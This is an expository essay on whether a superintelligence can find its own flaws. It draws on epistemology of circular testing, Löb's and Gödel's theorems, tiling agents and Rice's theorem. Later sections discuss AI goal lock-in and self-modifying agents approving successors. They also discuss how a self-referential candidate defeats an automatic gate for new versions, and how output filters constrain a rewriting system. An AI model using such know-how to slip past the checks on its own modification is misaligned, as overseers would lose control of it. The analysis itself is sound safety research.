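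Copies protect a design extremely well against random damage. Suppose a computer stores three copies of each bit, a single 0 or 1, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per day of flipping. Once a day the computer compares the three copies and resets any that differs from the other two. This fails only if at least two copies flip on the same day, which happens to a given bit about once in 900 million years. With five copies instead of three, failures are about 300,000 times rarer. The copies need to be far apart, so that one fire or flood can't damage several at once.

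Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) rely on this kind of storage in *AGI and lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of goals without loss. Institutions built on AGI could then, with high probability, pursue those goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by an intelligent agent would interrupt them.

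The argument holds whether or not the goals are good. Error correction compares each copy with the others, and so in effect with the original. It therefore preserves the original's mistakes along with everything else. If the original contains a wrong number and a stray particle changes it to the right one in a single copy, the next comparison changes it back.

A system that found a mistake in its own design could still deliberately rewrite every copy of itself, and error correction would then protect the new version. Its copies could even help find mistakes if they stopped being identical. Rereading the same data would leave a billion copies with the same gaps, but some might get a result that doesn't fit what the system believes if each ran a different experiment.

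## Testing assumptions with the same assumptions

A new experiment can correct a system only if the system interprets the result properly. To do that, it needs its instruments, memory and rules of inference, and to test one of these, it may have to rely on the same one it is testing. Philosophers have long worked on this problem, mostly by asking how people can know that their own senses are reliable.

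The philosopher William Alston considered the obvious way to test whether the senses are reliable, which is to check their track record. Someone collects a sample of beliefs formed by looking and listening, and takes the share that were true as an estimate of reliability. But to find out which were true, they have to look and listen again. Alston called this epistemic circularity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that it differs from ordinary circular argument, where the conclusion is also a premise. "My senses are reliable" is not a premise of the track-record argument, but anyone who had to defend the premises for long enough would end up appealing to it.

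Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion. He held a version of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable source. If the senses are reliable, then the beliefs in the sample are justified, and so is the conclusion drawn from them. But he objected that if crystal gazing is reliable, a crystal gazer can use it to establish its reliability in the same way. The argument therefore doesn't help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, which was the reason for the test. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared this kind of test to asking a man whether he is honest, since a liar would also say yes.

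### The fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel gave a simpler example in 2000. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge reads, without knowing whether it is reliable. Suppose her brother usually fills the tank overnight. Each morning she sees that the gauge reads full, concludes that the tank is full, and records that the two match. After a hundred matches, she infers that the gauge is reliable.

A hundred matches would be strong evidence that the gauge works if Roxanne had compared it with the tank itself. A gauge that was right only 90% of the time would match the tank on a hundred independent occasions about once in 38,000 tries. But she compared the gauge with her belief about the tank, which she had taken from the gauge. If the gauge were stuck at full, her notebook would contain the same hundred lines, so they are no evidence of whether it works.

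Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping. It is a problem for reliabilism because, if the gauge happens to be reliable, every step Roxanne takes is reliable too, and reliabilism then implies that she has learned something. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, shows that the problem also arises for any other theory on which people can trust a source before they have reason to think it reliable. His example is a man who tests his colour vision by looking at coloured cards. When a card looks red, the man concludes that it is red and counts this as a success for his eyes, though he could have predicted the successes before he saw any cards.

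In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum calls this a "no-lose investigation" and defines it by three conditions. The investigator starts without justification for a claim, knows the investigation will not justify the opposite claim, and knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it. Titelbaum argues that, apart from a few odd cases such as memory loss, no correct theory of justification allows this.

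He illustrates the point with a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The jester's stories all happen to be true, but the king learns nothing about him from them, because he would have heard equally convincing stories either way.

Roxanne could get out of the circle by putting a dipstick in the tank, but she would then be relying on the dipstick and her eyesight, and someone could ask how she knows those are reliable. If she must show that a source is reliable before using it, she needs a second source to show that, and a third to show that the second is reliable. Eventually she runs out of sources or returns to one she has already used. The ancient sceptics knew this as the problem of the criterion. A rule strict enough to forbid all circular testing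 would leave people knowing nothing, so most philosophers would rather allow some. They then have to explain why some circular tests seem worth more than others.

### Methods that estimate their own accuracy

David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) gave the problem a mathematical form. An inductive method is a systematic way of using evidence to decide how strongly to believe each hypothesis. Someone can use such a method to estimate a racehorse's speed, or to estimate how accurate inductive methods are, including the one being used. In Lewis's terms, a method "recommends" whichever method is most accurate by its own estimates, and it is immodest if it recommends itself.

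Lewis compares methods that evaluate methods to consumer magazines that rate consumer magazines. If a magazine rates a rival above itself, a reader who trusts it should switch to the rival. Likewise, nobody can consistently keep trusting a method that recommends a different one. But a method can recommend itself and still be worthless. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to see whether crystal gazing is reliable, and sees "Yes". He concludes that a good method must be "immodest", meaning that it recommends itself, but that immodesty isn't enough. Bayesian reasoners have a related confidence in themselves, since they expect their own beliefs to converge on the truth.

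Lewis then applied the requirement to a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Each of them adds a number of imaginary observations, λ, to the real ones and spreads these evenly over the possible kinds. If s objects have been observed, and sᵢ of them belong to kind i out of k kinds, the probability that the next object belongs to kind i is

(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ).

Suppose a bag contains red and white balls, and the first ball drawn is red. With λ = 2, the chance that the next is red is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two in three. With λ = 0, no imaginary observations moderate the real one, so the method gives 100%. A very large λ keeps the answer close to 50% until there is a lot of evidence.

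Lewis used a standard measure of accuracy, based on squared errors, to prove that exactly one method in this family is immodest for any given sample. But when the sample is empty or contains only one kind, that method is λ = 0, which no sensible person would use.

His formula also shows how a reasoner could move λ toward zero by repeatedly following its current method's advice. For a bag of ten balls from which none has been drawn, the advice from a method with the value λ is to switch to 9λ/(10 + λ). Starting from λ = 2, the successive values are 1.5, about 1.17 and about 0.95. After 40 steps the value is about 0.01. At zero, the reasoner would be certain, before seeing any balls, that any two of them had the same colour.

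Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty and blamed the measure of accuracy instead. The example is a warning for any system that uses its own scores to improve itself. Each new method in the sequence is an improvement by the previous method's estimates, yet the final method is absurd.

### Self-undermining and self-supporting flaws

A flaw in a system is self-undermining if reasoning with it produces evidence against it, and self-supporting if the system's reasoning supports it or leaves it unchanged.

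A weather forecaster who assumes that whatever happened today will happen again tomorrow will always be wrong in a town where sunny and rainy days alternate. Her flaw is self-undermining, because if she applies the same assumption to her own record, it implies that tomorrow's forecast will be wrong, as today's was.

Another forecaster lives in a desert town where every day is sunny. He assumes that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again, so he predicts rain every evening, with growing confidence. His forecasts have always failed, but by the same assumption they are unlikely to fail tomorrow. Each failure therefore makes him trust his method more.

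In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes minds that believe the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Asked why they keep using assumptions that never work, they answer that these have never worked before. He also gives an example in which the same evidence leads to opposite expectations. Nine balls are drawn from an urn, and three are red. If the urn-maker chose the chance of red at random, the next ball is red with probability 4/11. If the urn started with ten red and ten white balls, the probability is 7/11, because seven red and four white balls remain. Both calculations are correct, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal which assumption is wrong.

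Whether a flaw undermines itself can depend on the circumstances. If the forecaster who expects each day's weather to match the previous day's moved to the desert, all her forecasts would come true and she would find nothing wrong with her assumption. Lewis notes that immodesty likewise depends on the evidence. A system could pass a self-audit only because it had not yet met a situation in which its flaw mattered.

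### What a circular test can achieve

One defence of circular testing is that every reasoner has to start somewhere. Yudkowsky says there is no argument you could explain to a rock, because a listener has to be able to reason before an argument can have any effect. Alston similarly argued that if we replaced our ordinary ways of forming beliefs, the new ones would lack an independent defence too. A superintelligence could never start reasoning if it refused to use any method until it had justified that method from nothing.

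Yudkowsky holds that even basic assumptions are open to examination. He distinguishes refusing to question an assumption from questioning it as hard as possible while having to use it. A reasoner who finds a fault this way can correct it, then examine everything again with the improved method.

This is a good answer to someone who demands proof from nothing, but the desert forecaster could also say that he has to start somewhere and is doing his best with the mind he has. Yudkowsky replies that human minds did not come about at random, since natural selection would have eliminated creatures that expected the opposite of whatever usually happened. Training may do something similar for an AI, because developers discard systems that predict badly, but it gives much less protection on questions that it never tests. Yudkowsky's reply is also circular, as he admits, because it depends on the theory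 of evolution, which people accepted by reasoning from past evidence.

Circular tests are also useful because people can fail them. The man with the coloured cards learns nothing by looking at each card once, but he could shuffle them, look at each one again, and have a friend record whether his two answers agree. Suppose there are five colours, and he sees the right one 80% of the time and otherwise sees one of the other four at random. His two answers for a card will then agree only 65% of the time. With ten cards, he has about a 1.3% chance of getting through without a disagreement, so he will almost certainly discover that his colour vision is unreliable, even though he used nothing else to judge the colours.

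But if his eyes always swap red and green, he gives the same wrong answer twice and passes. A second look is very good at catching random errors but can't catch consistent ones. Cohen makes the same point about systematic errors, and grants that a lack of conflicting results is some evidence of reliability, but not enough to justify believing in it. Training a system to give consistent answers might turn some of its random errors into consistent ones, which a second look would miss.

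People have also abandoned deeply held beliefs while still reasoning from within them. Yudkowsky gives the example of believers who lose their religion after noticing that prayers go unanswered, or that parts of the story don't make sense by its own standards. They don't first empty their minds and evaluate the religion from outside.

Coherentists, who hold that beliefs support one another as a system, would say that the card test is too small, because a person's beliefs about colour also fit with labels on paint tins, what other people say, and readings from instruments. James Van Cleve objects that knowledge is still too easy to get this way, because the same circular reasoning can produce a coherent system. Roxanne's hundred notes, for example, agree perfectly with one another and with her conclusion.

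The better version of the coherentist's argument requires that the beliefs could have disagreed. Suppose Roxanne checks her fuel gauge against the amount of fuel the pump delivers when she fills up, and against the distance she has driven since. A good gauge would always agree with both. Suppose a faulty one would agree with each by luck one time in five, independently, and so with both one time in 25. If she first thought there was a 10% chance that the gauge was faulty, agreement with both checks would lower that to about 0.4%. She still relies on her eyes throughout, but a mistake in her eyesight would have to distort the readings in just the right way to make all three figures agree.

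Yudkowsky's example of worthless coherence is a sheet of paper with two statements on it, that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The statements are consistent, but they would be consistent whatever the real mass was. Coherence is valuable to the extent that false beliefs would probably have conflicted. It can therefore strongly support trust in a particular instrument or sense. It gives less support to the assumption that the future will resemble the past, because Roxanne also needs that assumption to trust the pump, the odometer and her eyes tomorrow.

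### Acting on evidence of one's own faults

People sometimes get evidence that their own thinking has gone wrong. Christensen (2021) gives the examples of disagreement with other people and psychological evidence of a sexist bias. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, because it bears on how well someone has handled the rest of their evidence. It is awkward to use because people who doubt their own judgment have to use that judgment to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* contrasts this with doubting someone else's judgment, which is not logically odd.

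The encyclopedia's *Higher-Order Evidence* discusses the case of Aisha, who reaches a conclusion and then has reason to fear that a lack of oxygen has impaired her thinking. If her reasoning was correct, her original evidence still supports the conclusion, so perhaps she should believe it. But perhaps she should suspend judgment, because she can't tell good reasoning from impaired reasoning by how it feels. The entry raises the possibility that two incompatible norms apply to her.

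How she should respond also depends on what kind of fault she may have. *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga, 2005) distinguishes an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to get things wrong. A compass that points in random directions is useless, but one that always points south is as good as a normal compass once its owner knows about it. Likewise, someone who answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time should stop trusting their answers, but someone who is right 30% of the time can reverse every answer and be right 70% of the time.

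Egan and Elga prove that there are limits to how mistaken people can reasonably think they are. For example, suppose a reasoner always believes whichever answer to a yes-or-no question it considers more likely. If it thinks "yes" is 60% likely to be right, it must think it has a 40% chance of being wrong. If it came to think it had a 70% chance of being wrong, it would consider "no" more likely and believe that instead. A consistent reasoner that knows what it believes can therefore never expect more than half of its current answers to such questions to be wrong.

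This limit means that a reasoner that takes the evidence against itself into account will change its answers, and will then expect the new ones to do at least as well as guessing. It does not mean that most of its answers are right. People are less consistent. *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito, 2010) describes cases in which people become more rational by believing that they tend to get a subject wrong.

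A superintelligence could most easily use evidence against itself when the suspect part was separate from the part weighing the evidence. If its sums often disagreed with a trusted calculator, it could stop doing sums in its head even if it was bad at them. But it would be in Aisha's position if the evidence cast doubt on its reasoning as a whole.

### A repair that stops halfway

A system may also correct part of what its critics see as a flaw and then be satisfied with the rest. The clearest example comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

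Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best effects. An agent that follows it takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what the predictor has already done, and taking the open box as well always adds $1,000. These agents usually find the closed box empty. They get $11,000 on average, while agents that take only the closed box get $990,000.

Now suppose the agent can rewrite its own decision rule on Tuesday. It knows that a predictor will read its program and fill the boxes on Wednesday, and that it will choose on Friday. The prediction has not yet been made, so a rewrite can affect it. If the agent rewrites itself to take only the closed box, it raises its expected winnings by $979,000. It therefore concludes, by its own causal reasoning, that it should adopt a different rule.

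The new rule must also cover Thursday, when the contents of the boxes are already fixed. If the agent still judged acts by their effects from that moment on, it would rewrite itself again to take both boxes, and a good predictor would have foreseen this. The agent must therefore adopt a rule that judges all its later choices, including further rewrites, by the effects it would expect on Tuesday from following such a policy.

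Suppose the agent faces another pair of boxes, which an equally accurate predictor filled on Monday. Nothing the agent does on Tuesday can affect that prediction. A rule that gave up the open box would lose $1,000, so the agent keeps taking both boxes whenever the prediction was made before the rewrite. It does the same if a predictor fills the boxes on Wednesday but uses a copy of the program made on Monday, because the rewrite doesn't affect that prediction either.

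When the rewritten agent audits itself, it finds nothing to fix. It already takes only the closed box when the rewrite could affect the prediction. In the remaining cases, by the only standard it uses, leaving the open box would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing. A critic who thinks the agent should always take one box would say it has fixed only half of the flaw and chosen an arbitrary cutoff at Tuesday. The critic can point out that agents who take only the closed box nearly always get $1 million, regardless of when the predictor examined them.

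Causal decision theorists agree with the agent that it should rewrite itself on Tuesday, because doing so causes the later predictor to put in the million. They also agree that it should take both of Monday's boxes. It is unlucky that the predictor rewards a disposition the agent didn't have on Monday, but giving up $1,000 on Friday won't change that. On their view, the line at Tuesday isn't arbitrary, because it separates the predictions the agent could influence from those it couldn't.

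The agent's reliance on causal effects is a self-supporting flaw if the critic is right, but not a flaw if the causal decision theorists are right. The agent's audit finds no flaw in either case, so its result can't settle the dispute.

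## Proving that one's own reasoning is sound

Philosophers disagree about how much a circular test is worth, but logicians can be more definite because they have an exact definition of proof. Two theorems show that no trustworthy system able to do ordinary arithmetic can prove that everything it can prove is true. A superintelligence that reasoned by formal proof therefore could not settle the matter this way. The theorems rule out less than people often suppose, though, and such a proof would be worth little anyway.

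A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting points, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms cover the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove false statements.

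PA is only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to use it to express statements about proofs. A formula is a string of symbols, so a number can encode it, much as a computer stores text. A number can also encode a whole proof, and checking the proof then becomes a calculation. "P is provable", written □P, becomes the statement that some number encodes a proof of P. If ⊥ stands for the contradiction 0 = 1, the statement that a system is consistent is ¬□⊥, or "0 = 1 is not provable".

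### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) applies to any system S that includes PA and whose axioms a computer could recognize. If S is consistent, then S can't prove its own consistency, written ¬□⊥.

Martin Löb published a more general theorem in 1955, in answer to a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. It applies to the same systems:

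If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

The statement □P → P means "if P is provable in S, then P". If S is sound, this is true for every P. But by Löb's theorem, S can prove the statement only when it can prove P itself.

The proof relies on three facts about S, all of which hold because checking a proof is a calculation that S can carry out:

(a) If S proves A, then S also proves □A.

(b) S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). In words, if "A implies B" and A are both provable, so is B.

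(c) S proves □A → □□A. In words, if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's encoding makes it possible to write a sentence L that is equivalent, provably in S, to "if L is provable, then P". Now suppose that S proves □P → P. Then S can also prove each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → P), because of what L is equivalent to.
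2. □L → □(□L → P), from line 1 by facts (a) and (b).
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2 by fact (b).
4. □L → □□L, by fact (c).
5. □L → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → P, from line 5 and the assumption that □P → P.
7. L, because line 6 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
8. □L, from line 7 by fact (a).
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

Gödel's theorem follows if P is the contradiction ⊥. The statement that S is consistent is the same as □⊥ → ⊥, so if S proved it, S would also prove ⊥.

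To prove its own soundness, S would have to prove □P → P for every P, including false ones. It would then prove every P and so be inconsistent. PA can prove "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it can prove 2 + 2 = 4.

A system S can come very close to proving its own consistency. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives an argument that S can carry out about itself. For any number g, if g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, S can confirm this by calculation. If g does encode one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including that g does not. So S can prove that, for every g, it has a proof that g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. But S can't conclude that no g encodes one, because that would be a proof of its own consistency.

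Both theorems assume unlimited time and memory. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, so running on a real computer does not alone exempt a system from the problem.

### Unsound systems that never contradict themselves

A system's inability to prove its own soundness is no sign of a flaw, because every consistent system covered by Gödel's theorem has the same limitation. Peano arithmetic, for example, can't prove its own soundness, yet hardly any mathematician doubts that it is sound.

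A system can find out that it is inconsistent. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a computer can list all proofs in order of length and look for one that ends in 0 = 1. If there is one, the search will eventually reach it. Insight can reveal a contradiction much faster than this search. Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his logical foundation for arithmetic in 1893, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that Frege could have found without outside information, since it followed from his own axioms.

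However, there is no general rule for when to stop searching for a contradiction. If a formula could give a maximum length for the shortest contradiction in any set of axioms, a computer could check every proof up to that length and decide whether the axioms are consistent. No algorithm can decide this for every set of axioms. A search that finds nothing therefore rules out contradictions only up to the length it has checked.

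Some false axioms never lead to a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is false, but adding it to PA produces no contradiction. If it did, PA could disprove the axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The enlarged system proves that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and it also proves of each particular number that it does not encode one. Checking numbers one by one never refutes the axiom, because there are always more to check.

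This particular system's unsoundness can be detected from what it proves. The system contains PA and asserts that PA is inconsistent, so it can prove that it is itself inconsistent. Any system that proves this is unsound, whether the conclusion is true or false.

Other false axioms leave no such clue. ZFC is the standard theory of sets, in which nearly all of mathematics can be expressed. Suppose ZFC is consistent, and someone adds to PA the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. The resulting system is unsound but consistent, and it does not prove its own inconsistency. A self-audit that consisted of searching for contradictions, or for a proof that contradictions exist, would never find either.

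Suppose a superintelligence proved, within its own system, that the system was consistent. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. Even if consistent systems could also prove their own consistency, such a proof would not distinguish them from inconsistent ones. But Gödel's theorem shows that, among the systems it covers, only inconsistent ones can prove their own consistency. If the theorem covers the superintelligence's system, the proof would therefore show that the system is inconsistent.

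The logician Dan Willard avoided Gödel's theorem by constructing weaker systems that prove their own consistency but cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Such a proof is still weak evidence, because an inconsistent system could also prove itself consistent. ZFC, a stronger system, proves that PA is consistent, but it assumes much more than PA does, so the proof offers little reassurance to anyone who seriously doubts PA.

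### Approving a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) describes a practical difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for an AI trying to improve itself. An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor like itself, which can approve another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in system S that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule. The agent can inspect the successor's program and prove that the successor will take only actions that S proves safe. To conclude that all these actions will be safe, the agent must go from "S proves the action is safe" to "the action is safe" for actions it can't foresee. Löb's theorem prevents S from proving that this step is valid in general.

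The agent could check each of the successor's proofs line by line before the successor acts on it. Löb's theorem does not stop an agent from accepting a proof it has checked. But the successor could then act no faster than the agent could check its proofs, and the agent wanted a faster successor.

Weaver describes a strange consequence that arises even if the second machine only proves theorems. A machine M knows that its assistant reasons correctly in S and that the assistant has proved A. M is allowed to act if A is true. It already knows that it will find no mistake in the proof, but it can't infer A until it has read all of it. M can have the same trouble without an assistant, if it has a short argument that a proof of A exists but the proof is too long for M ever to write out.

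One solution is to give the successor a weaker system. Let PA+1 be PA with an added axiom that PA is sound, PA+2 be PA+1 with an added axiom that PA+1 is sound, and so on. An agent that uses PA+1 can approve a successor that uses PA, but each generation loses a level. If an agent starts at PA+100, its descendants reach plain PA within a hundred generations.

Starting at an infinite level doesn't help. An agent whose system is stronger than every finite level can approve a successor at any finite level, even one trillion, but it has to pick one, and the countdown from there is finite.

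The lost levels affect which theorems can be proved. Goodstein sequences are sequences of whole numbers that follow a simple rule, and all of them eventually reach zero. The one that begins 4, 26, 41, 60 grows for an astronomically long time before it comes down. PA can prove that the sequence reaches zero for any particular starting number, but not for all starting numbers at once. PA with a suitable axiom about its own soundness can prove the general statement.

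Yudkowsky and Herreshoff kept the chain going without this loss by setting up an infinite series of systems, numbered from zero. Each system has the axiom that, if its own number does not encode a contradiction in ZFC, the next system is trustworthy. An agent can check its own number by calculation, so it can always approve the next agent. But if system 0 could prove that the condition holds for every number, it could prove its own soundness and would be inconsistent. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some number, and hence that ZFC is inconsistent. That conclusion is almost certainly false, but no calculation will ever refute it, and the agents keep their strength by accepting it.

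*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, an online post, describes a program X that only has to compare a possible successor with itself. X accepts Y as its successor if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts itself, since no program can lose sooner than itself. Someone who trusts PA can then argue that X never loses. X's designers built it so that it can't lose in one step. Its successor therefore can't lose in one step either, which means that X can't lose in two, and so on. X doesn't have to prove this conclusion itself. The argument is made from outside the system and holds only if PA is sound.

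### Ways round the obstacle

Some plausible ways around the obstacle fail badly. Suppose an agent counts an action as acceptable if it is safe or if the agent can prove that it is acceptable. Let C stand for "this action is acceptable". By definition, C is true if it is provable, so the agent can prove □C → C. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of C, so the agent approves every action, safe or not.

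Weaver's solution is to add the concept of assertibility. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Weaver's system can infer from A that A is assertible, but it has no rule for the reverse inference. It can show that each line of any of its own proofs is assertible, and so it proves that all its theorems are assertible. Weaver then allows an agent to act on "A is assertible" wherever it could act on A, so the machine M no longer has to read its assistant's proof.

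The system gives up the inference from assertible to true. In return, Weaver proves that if the underlying axioms of arithmetic are sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement and never proves that such a statement is assertible. But the system proves that all its theorems are assertible whether or not those axioms are sound. If the axioms are PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Everything follows from 0 = 1, so every statement is then assertible, and an agent with this system could justify any action.

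Weaver also finds it much harder to approve a successor that acts on its own than one that only proves theorems. His construction for approving one that acts uses an endless sequence of unspecified numbers, each one less than the number before. Ordinary whole numbers can't form such a sequence because they run out at zero, but no finite part of it leads to a contradiction. He admits that the system is nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution.

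Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proved that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right about them to any desired precision, though not always exactly. For example, a sentence G can be equivalent to "the system gives G a probability below 50%". If the probability were below 50%, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of G. If it were above 50%, the system would be certain that G was false. The probability must therefore be exactly 50%. The system can narrow it down to any range around 50%, such as 49.9% to 50.1%, but can never be sure of the exact value. This approach, called probabilistic reflection, lets a system know its own beliefs very accurately even when they are wrong, such as when it gives a false statement a probability of 99%.

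Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016 as a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. It treats the probabilities as prices and revises them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Such a system comes to trust its own future probabilities. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it already gives the statement about 90%. This trust falls short of certainty, and the method's guarantees hold only in the long run, with no set time by which they must take effect. They also don't require true axioms. If the system works from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, its probability for that axiom approaches 100%, and the same guarantee of trust in its future probabilities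 still holds.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't obstruct agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had not shown that such agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility, the average of their utility function weighted by probability. Their agents use versions of updateless decision theory, which recommends the policy that looked best at the outset rather than the act that looks best now. These results concern whether an agent keeps its properties over time, and those properties include any flaws it has.

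Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, tries to block the proof of Löb's theorem by removing fact (c). In logics of belief, the counterpart of fact (c) is the assumption that an agent that believes P also believes that it believes P. Most such logics also assume that the agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that if a logic with both assumptions contains self-referential sentences, it implies that the agent does believe a contradiction. He therefore drops the first assumption and instead requires that whenever an agent believes P, it considers it possible that it knows P. The agent can then believe that its beliefs are consistent, but it may fail to notice some of its beliefs.

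This doesn't help an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a formal system such as PA. For such an agent, fact (c) follows from arithmetic, so its designers can't leave it out.

Ahrenbach's logics also have a worse problem. He insists that a realistic logic must allow self-referential sentences, but his own logics become inconsistent if they allow a certain one. They cover knowledge as well as belief, and they assume that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows everything the logic proves. Let D be equivalent to "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, so the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know D, which makes D true. But this reasoning proves D within the logic, so the agent does know it. This contradiction is a version of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960, and it doesn't use fact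 (c). The argument doesn't apply to the part of the logics that covers only belief, because a belief can be false.

A more basic objection to all this work is that trust does not require proof. People rely on arithmetic without having proved it consistent. An agent that acts on its own proofs in S already treats S as sound, so it might as well trust its successor's proofs in S too.

An inconsistent system could prove its own consistency, so the agent loses very little evidence by not having such a proof from S. Its trust in S has to rest on other things, such as the plausibility of the axioms and a long record of results that agree with calculation.

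But somebody still has to design the agent. If the designers add an axiom that S is sound, they get a stronger system that can prove S is sound but can't prove its own soundness. If they extend the axiom to cover the new system as well, that system becomes inconsistent by Löb's theorem. They could instead write the trust into the rule for when the agent acts, as Weaver does, but they would then have to show that their rule is better than the one that approves everything.

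### What Rice's theorem rules out

A system choosing a successor may care less about the successor's proofs than about how the successor will behave. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program will ever open an airlock. Someone could use it to find out whether a calculation will ever finish, by writing a program that runs the calculation and then opens the airlock, and checking that program with the algorithm. The program opens the airlock if and only if the calculation finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will finish, so the airlock algorithm can't exist either. A similar argument rules out algorithms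 that predict other kinds of behaviour for every program.

The theorem applies to what programs do, not how they are written, so an algorithm can easily decide whether a program is less than 100 lines long. It also doesn't make any particular program impossible to check. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print a zero will clearly never open an airlock.

### Claims that self-modification is unverifiable

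Several papers from 2026 apply these ideas to AI systems that rewrite themselves. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed new version of an agent. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

In the proof, the old agent answers 0 to a certain question, and a new version counts as an improvement if it answers 1. One candidate contains a copy of the gate and of its own program. It runs the gate on itself, then answers 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that is not an improvement or rejects one that is.

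Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but they extend it in two ways. First, no procedure can always find even one improvement in a list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the program that generates the list. Second, no gate that tosses coins can be right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate, because an ordinary program could replace it by working through all the possible coin tosses and taking the majority verdict. Moser and colleagues also wrote the main proofs in Lean, so there is little reason to doubt the mathematics.

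The result rules out a gate that makes no mistakes in either direction, but a gate can still avoid accepting bad versions if it is allowed to miss some improvements. It could accept a new version only when the version comes with a formal proof that it is better. If the proof system is sound, this gate rejects the trick candidate, which then answers 1, so the gate has missed an improvement but accepted nothing bad. In practice it might miss many other useful improvements, since good changes often come without proofs. Missing them slows progress but does not introduce undetected flaws.

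In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can tell, from a system being safe now, whether it will be safe after its next change. He represents self-modification as a computable operation that turns one program into the next, and his argument again uses Rice's theorem, applied here to the property of staying safe. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

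Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that can check a non-trivial property of behaviour for every program, but a developer only needs a method that works for one particular program, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. Suppose a system has an inner part that can run any program and rewrite itself without limit, and all the system's output passes through a small fixed filter that replaces any number above 100 with 100. If the inner part can't alter or bypass the filter, the system will never output a number above 100, however the inner part rewrites itself. The proof is short, even though this is the kind of property that Rice's theorem covers.

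Gumbau Mezquita regards protective layers of this kind as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. The filter does sacrifice something, because the system can't rewrite it or report numbers above 100, but that is far less than giving up generality. The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to write a filter for "no harm to anyone", whereas "no number above 100" is easy to enforce at the point of output.

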